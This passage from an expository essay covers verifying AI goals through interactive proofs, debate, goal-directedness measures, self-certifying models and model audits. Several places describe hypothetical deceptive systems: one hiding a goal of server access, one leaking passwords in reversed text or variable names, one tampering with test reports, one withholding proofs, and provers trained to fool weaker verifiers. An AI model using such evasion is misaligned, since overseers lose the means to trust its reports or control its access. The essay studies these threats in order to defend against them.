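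They suggest that redundancy could make more tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but the definition also allows for a liar who chooses which answers to change. Suppose 101 lawyers judge each of the 10,000 clauses, for a total of 1,010,000 answers. Reversing a unanimous verdict on one clause takes 51 false answers, about 0.005% of the total, so the contract is still far from 1%-robust.

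The second way around the impossibility needs only one question, however long the task is. It works if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, one whose variables are raised only to small powers. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier then checks that they match at a random point. Any mismatch would appear at almost every point, as with the straight lines in sum-check.

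But the verifier has to ask the oracle about that random point, which raises the same problem as the contract with x1 = 5. A trusted computer with a complete database could calculate the answer, but a lawyer couldn't. So of the two approaches, only the one for robust tasks suits human judgement directly.

Both also require a description of the procedure the system was supposed to follow. The managers could check that it had applied their criteria to thousands of job applications, even if they had no time to apply the criteria themselves. They couldn't check a task they didn't know how to break into steps, and Chen and colleagues leave that problem open.

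### Weak judges in practice

Researchers have also measured how well weaker judges do with real models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) studied four games in which one AI system oversees another, and fitted curves to show how success depends on each system's general ability, measured on an Elo scale like the one for chess.

Engels then considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. For a total gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The estimated chance was lower for stronger systems. These figures are projections from games played by models from early 2025.

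*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested when debate helps, using code and logic problems whose answers a program could check. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. It didn't help in two pairings of models, where the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, apparently taking its word instead. Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

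Very weak judges may do better if the two sides cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but worsened the results of two stronger groups of judges by 3.7% and 2.8%.

People seem to be better judges of debates than weaker models are. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models, all concerning ten scientific and technological discoveries. People's judgements improved, but the results for models were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The first change was barely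 statistically significant, and the second narrowly missed significance. With more than 40 experiments, about two would probably look significant by chance, so neither result is strong evidence by itself.

This is encouraging for debates with human judges, but current experiments may be too easy. In August 2026, Irving, who had left AISI and co-founded the research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale". He said that models' accuracy breaks down after a few turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours. This might be why the rebuttal rounds added nothing. It also means that these experiments provide little evidence about long debates between much stronger systems, where Irving expects obfuscated arguments to become a problem.

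## Stating a claim about goals so that a proof could establish it

The prover and the verifier have to agree on a formula before the verifier can check a claim like "Its goal is to write working software." The managers could try at least four formulas. The later ones come closer to what people mean by a goal but are harder to write down.

### Safe on every input

Let f(x) be the system's output on input x, and let S(x, y) be 1 if y is a safe output for x and 0 if it isn't. The simplest claim is

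for every input x, S(x, f(x)) = 1

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses a similar definition. A function assigns each output an amount of harm, and a system is perfectly safe if its output has zero harm on every input.

A proof of this claim would be very useful. A system that recognises tests can mislead testers, but the proof would also cover inputs that the system sees only in real use. Whatever its goal, the system couldn't produce an output that S forbids unless someone changed its weights.

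However, S may allow harmful outputs. Suppose S forbids any output that contains a stored password. A system could still smuggle a password out by writing it backwards or spelling it with the first letters of its variable names. The engineers could extend S to forbid these tricks, but a cleverer system might find others.

S also applies to outputs, but the managers care about results. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, separates an agent's intentions from its actions and their outcomes, and warns that a guarantee about one is not a guarantee about the others. For example, a system could send only polite and truthful emails and still persuade an administrator to give it access to the servers. So a system whose real goal was to gain that access could satisfy the claim, as long as it could pursue the goal with outputs that S allows.

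### A bound on the failure rate

A weaker claim allows rare failures:

P(S(x, f(x)) = 0) ≤ ε, for x drawn from D

Here D is a distribution of inputs and ε is the highest acceptable failure rate. Random tests can support such a claim without a prover, but only if ε is not too small. If D has a formula, a prover can help with much smaller values of ε. Suppose the inputs are the roughly 1.3 × 10^30 strings of 100 bits, all equally likely. With the sum-check protocol, a prover could convince the verifier that exactly 1,000 of them cause failures, a rate below one in a billion billion billion.

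Real bug reports don't follow a formula, and the company has only a sample of past ones. In 2021, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues studied interactive proofs for when the verifier knows the distribution only through examples. The prover claims that a model is nearly as accurate as the best one in some class. The verifier tries to check this with less data than it would need to train a model, or with data that is easier to get. For one class of models, it needs far fewer random examples than training would take, but for another it needs almost as many.

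A system with a different goal can easily satisfy a bound on its failure rate, because it may need only one opportunity to act on that goal. If D almost never includes that opportunity, the system's failure rate can be practically zero, as with the rule hidden behind a serial number.

### Behaviour that a goal explains

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formula that does include goals. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps them predict what it will do. The formula compares a prediction made by assuming that the system acts at random with one made by assuming that it tends to choose actions that do well according to a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number.

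In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and runs towards it 80% of the time. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model of an imperfect cheese-seeker makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(βU), where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. Setting β to about 0.69 gives the right 80%. The average logarithm of the probability that this model assigns to the mouse's moves is

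0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

For random guessing it is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The managers' claim could then be that their system scores highly for U, and at least as highly as for any rival utility function in some stated class:

score(U) ≥ score(V), for every V in the class

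A proof would show that U predicts the system's behaviour in the tested environment at least as well as the rivals do, but the system could still have another goal.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention the simple correction of making the score negative for any system that does worse than random.

Separating means from ends is much harder. Suppose the system can affect its chances of getting onto the servers only through the quality of its programs. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues then implies that the system will look at least as directed towards the quality of its programs as towards getting onto the servers, even if getting onto the servers is its only goal. The managers most want to tell these two goals apart.

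The goal that best explains an agent's behaviour can also be narrower than its actual goal. In one experiment, an agent on a 4-by-10 grid had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the region, the best strategy was still to head for its nearest squares. A goal of reaching only those squares therefore explained the behaviour better than the reward the agent was maximising.

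The result also depends on what the researchers choose to measure. Any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text would be uninformative. They also expect that computing the measure may be intractable for large systems.

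In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that there is no general way to decide how finely to specify a goal. A mouse's goal could be described as cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese right now. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This may be a stricter standard than the managers need, since they can leave many details of their system's goal open if those details would never lead to harm. But the managers do need to distinguish "write working software" from "write software that passes the company's tests", and the system's record so far may fit both.

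### Why behaviour doesn't settle preferences

Even if the managers knew what their system would do in every possible situation, they couldn't work out its goals from that alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π, a complete rule for how to act:

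p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π.

Deep Blue's moves fit three descriptions equally well. It may want to win and choose the moves that its search rates best for winning, it may want to lose and choose the moves that its search rates worst for losing, or it may want nothing and simply play these moves. Watching more games can't show which description is correct, because all three predict the same move in every position.

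Most people would choose the first description because the others seem contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations isn't enough to justify that choice. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so the second description is about as simple as the first. Descriptions like the third may be simpler than the first. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because a description's simplicity depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about the agent's planner or reward that observation can't provide.

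Even if the descriptions agree about every action, it matters which one is true when somebody changes the system. Suppose engineers replace Deep Blue's planner with a better one that pursues whatever reward the machine contains. Deep Blue would get stronger if that reward were for winning, but it would start losing if the reward were for losing. Its programmers can avoid the problem by reading the code, which contains both the score and the instruction to maximize it.

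### A goal inside the system

The fourth formula describes this kind of internal structure. Let r(x, a) be a number that some component of the system computes for each option a on input x. The claim has two parts:

r(x, a) = U(x, a), for every x and a

f(x) = the option a with the highest r(x, a)

To show that r causes the choice and isn't merely correlated with it, the managers could also require that if an engineer overwrites the values of r, the system chooses according to the new values.

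A proof of all this would rule out the reversed description of Deep Blue. It would also come closer than the other formulas to what people mean when they say a system has a goal. But a trained network may contain nothing that fits the formula, even if it pursues a goal reliably. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, and one system may implement it in several ways at once.

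They also argue that a goal can depend partly on the world outside the system. In a maze where only the cheese is yellow, a mouse that looks for anything yellow behaves like a mouse that wants cheese, although nothing in its head represents cheese. A proof that covered every input would have to include mazes with other yellow things, such as lemons.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a classifier could recognise a network's task from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, which isn't much like pursuing a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that their choice of classifier may have caused the failure.

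A system that wanted to get onto the servers might contain a component that rates programs by how well they work, and might follow those ratings as long as doing so helped it get access. To rule out this system, the formula must hold on inputs where the two goals conflict, such as an offer of server access in exchange for a broken program. Checking the component on ordinary bug reports would not be enough.

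Different internal mechanisms can produce the same output. A report might show a program passing all its tests either because the program works or because the system tampered with the report. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives reasons to think that, at least in theory, there could be pairs of clearly different mechanisms that no efficient method can tell apart. That would be a serious problem for many approaches to alignment.

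### How hard these claims are to check

Even the simplest of the four claims, that a system is safe on every input, can be very hard to check. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, is the most general result. For any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, no method can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

No method can check every system for safety. For any program Q, we can build a system that runs Q and then leaks a password if Q finishes. This system is safe exactly if Q runs forever, so a method that could check every system for leaks could also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. Jilk proved a version of this result for agents, but noted that it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular agent. For example, an agent that never does anything is easy to verify.

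Rice's theorem applies to programs that might run forever. A network with a fixed input size always finishes, so checking every input is possible in principle but could take far too long. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Großmann cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. One source of the difficulty is that each unit can be on or off, so 300 units have up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

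Most language models use a design called the transformer. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simplified kind in which each position in a text draws on exactly one other position at each step. They proved that deciding whether such a network accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is like PSPACE except that the memory limit can grow exponentially. If "accepts" means "does something forbidden", the problem is to decide whether any input makes the network do something forbidden.

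The proof uses networks that check whether a text contains a correct record of an enormous count. The size of the network grows only as a power of n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which is more than 10^308 for n = 10. No customer will ever enter such a text, so the managers can avoid this source of difficulty by asking only about inputs that fit into their system.

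Agarwal (2026) proved in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* that no procedure for verifying alignment can be sound, cover every input and always run in polynomial time, although any two of the three are possible. According to Großmann, Agarwal found the problem to be NP-hard for networks without loops and undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation.

Yao proved that checking perfect safety is coNP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is true for every setting of its variables. Yao presents this as one of five proofs that alignment through machine learning is impossible.

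But all of these are worst-case results. They show that some systems are hard to check, but the managers' system may not be one of them. Verification tools have made substantial progress on networks without loops, according to Bergsträßer and colleagues, though transformers remain largely out of reach.

Yao replies that worst cases matter more for advanced AI, because a capable system looks for them. This is a good reason to want a guarantee that covers the worst *input*, but not to think that a given system is among the hardest to verify, unless somebody designed it to be. A saboteur might do that, but the managers can refuse any system that comes without a proof.

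Yao also argues that the hardness applies to realistic safety standards, such as one failure in a billion. But Yao estimates that the failure rates that are hard to check get exponentially smaller as systems become more expressive. By that estimate, a standard of one in a billion would be outside the hard range for large systems. About three billion random tests without a failure would be enough to support it, if the tests resemble real use and someone can tell whether each output is safe.

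### What a prover changes

The hardness results mostly apply to a verifier working alone. Interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, including those in coNP, so Yao's result doesn't rule out convincing a weak verifier that a system is safe on every input.

EXPSPACE-complete questions are outside PSPACE, so single-prover interactive proofs can't settle them. But if the managers limit the claim to inputs of a reasonable length, it is back in coNP.

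The honest prover may still have to do an infeasible amount of work, such as going through all the combinations for a network with 300 ReLU units. The work is much easier if somebody knows why the system is safe, just as we know that the hash program prints only even numbers because of the doubling step. The managers could therefore ask developers to build systems together with their proofs, although nobody knows how to do this for large trained networks.

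*Program analysis is harder than verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) supports the same division of labour. It compares checking a given statement about a program with finding a true one. Finding one is strictly harder if there are infinitely many possible statements.

### Does every supervisor need a supervisor?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that people can't solve the problem by having one AI system supervise another. The argument goes roughly as follows:

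1. A supervisor that is weaker than the system can inspect only a limited part of its behaviour.
2. The system can misbehave outside that part.
3. So an adequate supervisor must be a general intelligence too.
4. That supervisor then needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end.

The problem starts with (1), where Gumbau Mezquita's proof assumes that the supervisor's verdict depends only on how the system behaves on a limited set of inputs. This is true of a tester who can only try inputs, but a verifier may also have the code or a proof. The sum-check protocol and Anna's proof about legal moves both cover cases that the verifier never tries.

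Gumbau Mezquita later accepts that a system could attach a proof of safety to each action and that checking these proofs would stay fast. The system couldn't take a safe action if the proof was too complicated, which is a real drawback, but the checker wouldn't need to be generally intelligent.

There is also a problem with (4). The theorem about endless supervision assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself in a way that can make it unsafe, whereas a proof checker can be a short program that never changes. People still have to make sure the checker is correct, but they can do so by reading it.

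The argument does work against a supervisor that judges a system only by watching it. A company that uses one AI system to watch another, with no proof about either, has to trust the one that is watching. A proof about a system's current code may stop applying once the system modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita suggests that the system could pause after each change until someone has checked it again, which would make it slower and less available.

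### Explanations that fall short of proof

A system might be safe on every input even if no short proof of its safety exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has looked for a weaker kind of evidence that might be available more often.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes its idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in pi, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason why it shouldn't be true.

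In 2023, ARC turned this into a conjecture about circuits. It concerns circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits and are reversible, which means that different inputs always give different outputs. In the case ARC considered, no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. This would be very surprising for a random circuit. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2^n chance of producing such an output, so about 2^n of them should do so. For n = 10, that is about 1,024 inputs, and the chance of finding none is roughly e^(−1024).

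If a circuit does have this property, its structure presumably explains why. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier with two features:

- For every circuit that has the property, some short piece of advice makes the verifier accept.
- For at least 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as an explanation. It is weaker than a proof because the verifier may accept a few circuits that lack the property. If the verifier had to be right about every circuit, the advice would be a short certificate for a claim about every input, and theorists don't expect all such claims to have short certificates.

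The conjecture remains unproved. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, given a plausible extra assumption. ARC's confidence in its research agenda partly depends on the conjecture, according to the forum version of its post *a computational no coincidence principle*.

If something similar holds for trained networks, the managers could hope for a short explanation whenever their system's good behaviour would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence. But somebody would still have to find the explanation, and the conjecture provides no method for doing so. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a shift in 2025 towards the more concrete aim of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. Success could help bound failure rates, because sampling misses the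 rarest failures.

### The specification gap

Every method so far starts with a formula that someone has to write. The specification gap is the difference between the formal statement that was proved and what people meant by it.

Suppose an engineer asks for a proof that a sorting routine always returns a list in increasing order. A routine that always returns an empty list provably satisfies this, but the engineer also wanted the output to contain the same items as the input. That condition is easy to add, and the two conditions cover nearly everything people mean by sorting. "Working software" has to meet many more conditions, and engineers may not discover that they left one out until a customer complains.

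The gap is widest for a goal such as "do what people want", which has no agreed formula. Großmann gives several reasons. People disagree with one another, and one person's instructions, intentions and interests can conflict. People also don't know all the consequences of their requests. An AI system might help a drug company improve the way two proteins bind, and everyone involved might approve until a new pathogen appears that relies on almost the same interaction. What people want also changes over time, partly because of the AI systems they use.

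*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* models alignment as reaching approximate agreement on a set of objectives. In this model, with enough objectives or participants, some of the work of reaching agreement becomes unavoidable, however much computing power the participants have. The paper concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and that people have to shorten the list or set priorities.

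Großmann also discusses a proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling to align AI systems with principles that come out of a fair process, so that nobody has to settle which values are correct. He finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

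## Systems that certify themselves and what the prover wants

The managers could ask their system to write the proof, since it is their most capable prover. Suppose they have found a formula for the goal they care about. They tell the system that it can run on the company's servers once it proves that the formula is true of its own weights.

Here the system only writes the proof, and a short program that the managers trust checks it, so the managers don't rely on the system's own report that it is safe. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) warns that a system that verifies itself may contain an error that makes it wrongly report that it is correct. A dishonest system would make the same report on purpose. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle, because the managers don't need the system to prove that all its own proofs are reliable.

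If the checker accepts a proof, soundness makes the system's motives irrelevant. They matter a great deal when no proof arrives, because completeness depends on the prover being willing and able to produce one.

### When no proof arrives

Suppose the managers think the system is equally likely to be good, meaning that the formula is true of it, or bad. A good system would certify itself 90% of the time, and a bad one never could. If the system stays silent, Bayes' rule gives

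P(good | silence) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

So silence lowers the probability that the system is good from 50% to 9%. Now suppose a good system would succeed only 10% of the time:

P(good | silence) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

Here the managers learn almost nothing if the system offers no proof, although a valid proof would still settle the question. With today's networks, a good system would probably have almost no chance of proving a claim about its own goals, so the managers would learn even less from its silence.

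Asking again may not help, because whatever prevented the first proof may be permanent. In that case, the probability of "good" stays at 47%. If each attempt instead had an independent 10% chance of success, ten failures would lower it to about 26%.

The managers could refuse every system that doesn't certify itself. This would be safe, but in the second example they would turn away nine good systems out of ten.

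### Why a good system might stay silent

To certify itself, a good system has to know its goal, be able to prove it, and be willing to. Suppose 80% of good systems know their goals, half of those can prove them, and 90% of the ones that can are willing to. Then 36% of good systems certify themselves, and a system that stays silent has a 39% probability of being good.

A system may contain no description of its own goal. Deep Blue had a criterion for choosing moves but no description of that criterion, so it couldn't have answered questions about it. A network might similarly pursue a goal reliably without representing that it does. If it studied its own weights to find out, it would face the same problem as researchers who try to interpret networks, though perhaps with more ability.

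A system may also know something that it can't prove. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives the example of an agent that must produce pictures of cats with no hidden messages in them. An agent that hid no message knows that it didn't, but the picture contains no evidence of this.

Arbital also gives a mathematical version. Someone has to choose a 256-bit number that isn't the SHA-256 hash of any short text beginning with 111. Tossing a coin 256 times will almost certainly produce an allowed number, because short texts account for a tiny share of the possible hashes. The person who tossed the coin knows this, but someone who sees only the number can't rule out a forbidden hash. A comment on the entry notes that in such cases there is a short proof that something is bad, but none that it is good. "This system has no hidden aim" could be a claim of this kind. Requiring a provably random choice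 would fix the hash example, but the entry expresses doubt that this works for very different problems.

Finally, a system may have a proof and prefer to withhold it. A good system might do so because it expects the managers to use the certificate to justify a project that the system considers harmful. It might also be protecting confidential information that the proof would reveal. A proof that reveals only that the claim is true could help in that case. A bad system may know exactly what its goal is and be able to prove it, but have strong reasons to keep the goal hidden.

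The managers observe the same silence in each case, but each case would need a different remedy. Better interpretability tools might help a system that doesn't know its goal, and better proof methods might help one that can't prove it. Neither would make an unwilling system provide a proof.

### Paying for the truth

In 2012, Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali proposed rational proofs, in which the verifier pays the prover according to a rule that makes the truth the most profitable answer. This gives even a dishonest prover a reason to answer truthfully, provided it wants the money.

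Take the program with three settings that leaks a password for 3 of its 8 combinations. The prover claims that a fraction p of the combinations leak. The verifier runs the program on one random combination and sets x to 1 if it leaks and 0 if it doesn't. The payment in dollars is

1 − (x − p)²

If the true fraction is q, the average payment works out to

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the prover's claim, and the average payment is highest when p = q. The truthful answer, 3/8, earns about 77 cents on average, while a claim of 4/8 always earns 75 cents. A prover that wants to earn as much as possible will therefore tell the truth, and the verifier learns the count from one message and one run of the program.

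But the penalty for lying can be extremely small. Suppose a program has 100 settings and exactly one combination of them causes a leak. A prover that claims there are no leaks loses, on average, 2^(−200) of the maximum payment. Even with a maximum of a hundred trillion dollars, the loss would be far less than a billionth of a cent. A prover that cared only about money would still tell the truth, but almost any other interest would outweigh the penalty.

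The managers therefore have to know what the prover values before they can use a rational proof. If their system wants to get onto the servers, a false claim of safety may be worth more to it than any payment. They would have to offer something it wants even more, and they couldn't choose that without knowing its goal, which is what they were trying to find out.

Rewards are safer when managers add them to an ordinary proof than when they rely on a rational proof. If the managers are wrong about what the system values, rewarding it for a valid ordinary proof may not get them a certificate, but the same mistake with a rational proof may lead them to believe a false claim.

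### Training provers and verifiers together

Developers can also try to train a network to supply proofs. In 2021, Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games, in which one neural network, the prover, sends a message and another, the verifier, gives a verdict. Training rewards the verifier for correct verdicts and the prover for getting its claims accepted. This is meant to teach the verifier to ignore empty persuasion, so that the prover can succeed only by supplying real evidence.

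In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with language models and school mathematics problems. They trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions and "sneaky" ones to write incorrect solutions that the verifier would accept. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) reports that the helpful provers became more accurate during training and the verifiers became harder to fool. People with limited time also found the solutions easier to check.

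Hammond and Adam-Day showed that the game with a single message can establish only claims in NP, such as those that a seating plan can certify. They designed a version in which the networks exchange many messages, which in theory lets the game establish claims in PSPACE. They also proved that a pair of strategies in this version is a valid proof system exactly when it is close to an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then responds as well as it can.

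The theorem applies when training improves the verifier's worst-case performance, but ordinary training improves its average performance. Hammond and Adam-Day say that finding such an equilibrium is far from straightforward. The theorem therefore describes what training should aim for, and a trained pair of networks may fall short of it.

They tested several protocols on Python programs. For each programming problem, they took two human solutions and had a model insert a subtle bug into one, usually by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. After training, the verifier was about 11% more accurate with the many-message protocol than when it was trained alone. However, a different training scheme also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so some of the original improvement may have come from comparing the protocol with a weak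 baseline.

A smaller experiment used graphs with about ten points each. The verifiers that benefited most were too small to solve the problem alone but large enough to learn how to question the prover.

The managers would have trouble using this method for goals, because the verifier learns from labelled examples. Hammond and Adam-Day knew which programs had bugs because they had inserted the bugs themselves. To train a verifier to judge goals, the managers would need many systems whose goals they already knew. They could plant goals in some systems, but the verifier might learn to recognise the traces of planting. The method also trains a powerful prover partly to mislead a weaker verifier, as Hammond and Adam-Day warn, and this is risky when the prover's goal is unknown.

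### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train only the prover. A person writes the verifier and proves that it is sound.

A model is β-self-proving if, on inputs from a given distribution, it produces an answer and convinces the verifier of it with probability at least β. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, then the model is right at least β − s of the time. For example, with β = 0.96 and s = 0.01, at least 95% of its answers are correct. More usefully, someone who needs one particular answer can run the verifier on it instead of relying on an average.

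Their test task was finding the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and there is a short proof:

212 = 4 × 53, 159 = 3 × 53, and 212 − 159 = 53

The first two equations show that 53 divides both numbers. The third shows that any number that divides both must also divide 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

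Amit and colleagues describe two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations that ended with the verifier accepting. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own conversations with a simulated verifier, and training reinforces the ones the verifier accepts. The second method requires a model that already convinces the verifier some of the time, so developers can train the model with transcript learning first. The best version proved its answer on 96% of inputs, according to Paper Notes' online summary, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*.

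When training examples are hard to find, it may be easier to make them backwards. Suppose the model has to produce a large prime p and the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 for a given p could take far too long. A developer can instead multiply some primes together, add 1, and test whether the result is prime, trying again if it isn't.

But self-proving models prove that their answers are correct, which doesn't show what their goals are. Lecture slides from MIT define the claim being proved as the model's output equaling the correct output. A system that wanted to get onto the company's servers could still prove every greatest common divisor correctly. Chen and colleagues also note that the method is meant for computations that already have interactive proofs. Nobody has such a proof system for the goals of a large network, so there is no verifier to train the model against.

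### Verifiers who make mistakes

In an ordinary interactive proof, the verifier carries out every check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what happens if the verifier is a person who gets tired and makes mistakes.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a language model generates a conference schedule along with a claim that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything that must be true for the claim to hold, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and checks randomly chosen items against the original records. The guarantees depend on what Zhang and colleagues call an effective verifier. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model outputs, and the person must have a known minimum chance of carrying it out correctly. A good answer to a correctly performed check must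 never count against a true claim. The person must also be able to gather enough evidence before running out of attention.

Suppose there are 100 requirements and the schedule violates one. A random check that the organiser performs correctly misses the conflict with probability q = 0.99. If the organiser performs each check correctly with probability c = 0.9, the chance that the schedule passes a check is at most

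1 − c(1 − q) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991

Reducing the chance of accepting a false claim to 5% takes 332 passed checks, far more than most people would have patience for. A true claim also has to pass all of them. The organiser's chance of making no mistakes is 0.9^332, less than one in a trillion, so a correct schedule will almost certainly be rejected.

Other checks are much stronger. If someone claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, a quick random test catches a wrong result at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate, using assumed figures for human reliability, that five such tests would limit the chance of accepting a false result to 3.3%. Repeating the whole multiplication would only limit it to 6.2%, because people are more likely to make a mistake in a long calculation.

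They have not yet tested the method on people. An earlier study, *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), used language models as both prover and verifier. The prover answered a multiple-choice question and supported its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier could accept, reject or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds. The researchers counted an answer as reliable if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

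The results depended on how much the verifier knew. On 198 graduate-level science questions, with GPT-5.4 as the prover and GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier, 97.6% of the answers counted as reliable were correct, compared with 62.8% of the rest. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, 15.2% of the answers counted as reliable were correct. That was about 7 percentage points lower than for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the verifier challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate.

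These experiments also let us estimate how likely an answer is to be correct when it isn't accepted. On the science questions, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54% of the prover's correct initial answers without a change and 4% of its wrong ones. Starting from even odds, a failure to win acceptance lowers the probability that an answer is correct to 32%. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted 25% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones, so failure raises the probability slightly, to 52%, and is not evidence that the answer is wrong.

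Zhang and colleagues then told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions. Haiku accepted 6.1% of them, or 9.1% when Sonnet also had instructions to keep up a convincing defence and knew that the verifier was a smaller model. The difference could be due to chance. Both rates are much too high for a decision with serious consequences, and a prover trained to fool Haiku might fool it more often.

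The researchers don't offer any of this as a method for checking goals. Zhang and colleagues exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input and say that their protocol doesn't solve alignment.

### Certifying a model's average behaviour

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) comes closer to certifying a whole system. The prover is usually the company that owns a model, and it makes a claim about a statistic, such as how often the model produces harmful outputs.

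Suppose a company claims a rate of 2%, and an auditor wants to know whether that is right to within about one percentage point. In the simplest version of the protocol, the auditor chooses 10,000 random test inputs. The company runs the model on all of them and reports which outputs were harmful. The auditor compares the average with the claim and rechecks a random few hundred. To hide a full percentage point, the company has to lie about at least 100 of the 10,000 outputs. The chance that 300 random checks miss all of those lies is about

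0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If the auditor wanted ten times the precision, the company's work would grow a hundredfold but the number of rechecks only tenfold.

If a public program generates the test inputs, a lottery draw can select which ones to use, and many auditors can share the company's results. The certificate then covers artificial inputs, which may differ from what customers send. To use real inputs instead, the auditor has to collect all 10,000, although the company still does most of the evaluation.

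The company and the auditor may also disagree about which outputs are harmful. Couteau and colleagues allow for this if the margin is more than twice the average disagreement. For example, if the company and the auditor disagree about 1% of outputs, the auditor needs a margin of more than two percentage points to certify the rate.

The company must not change the model once the audit begins. Even then, the certificate only bounds the failure rate, so it wouldn't expose a system that was waiting for a rare opportunity.

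### Systems that certify one another

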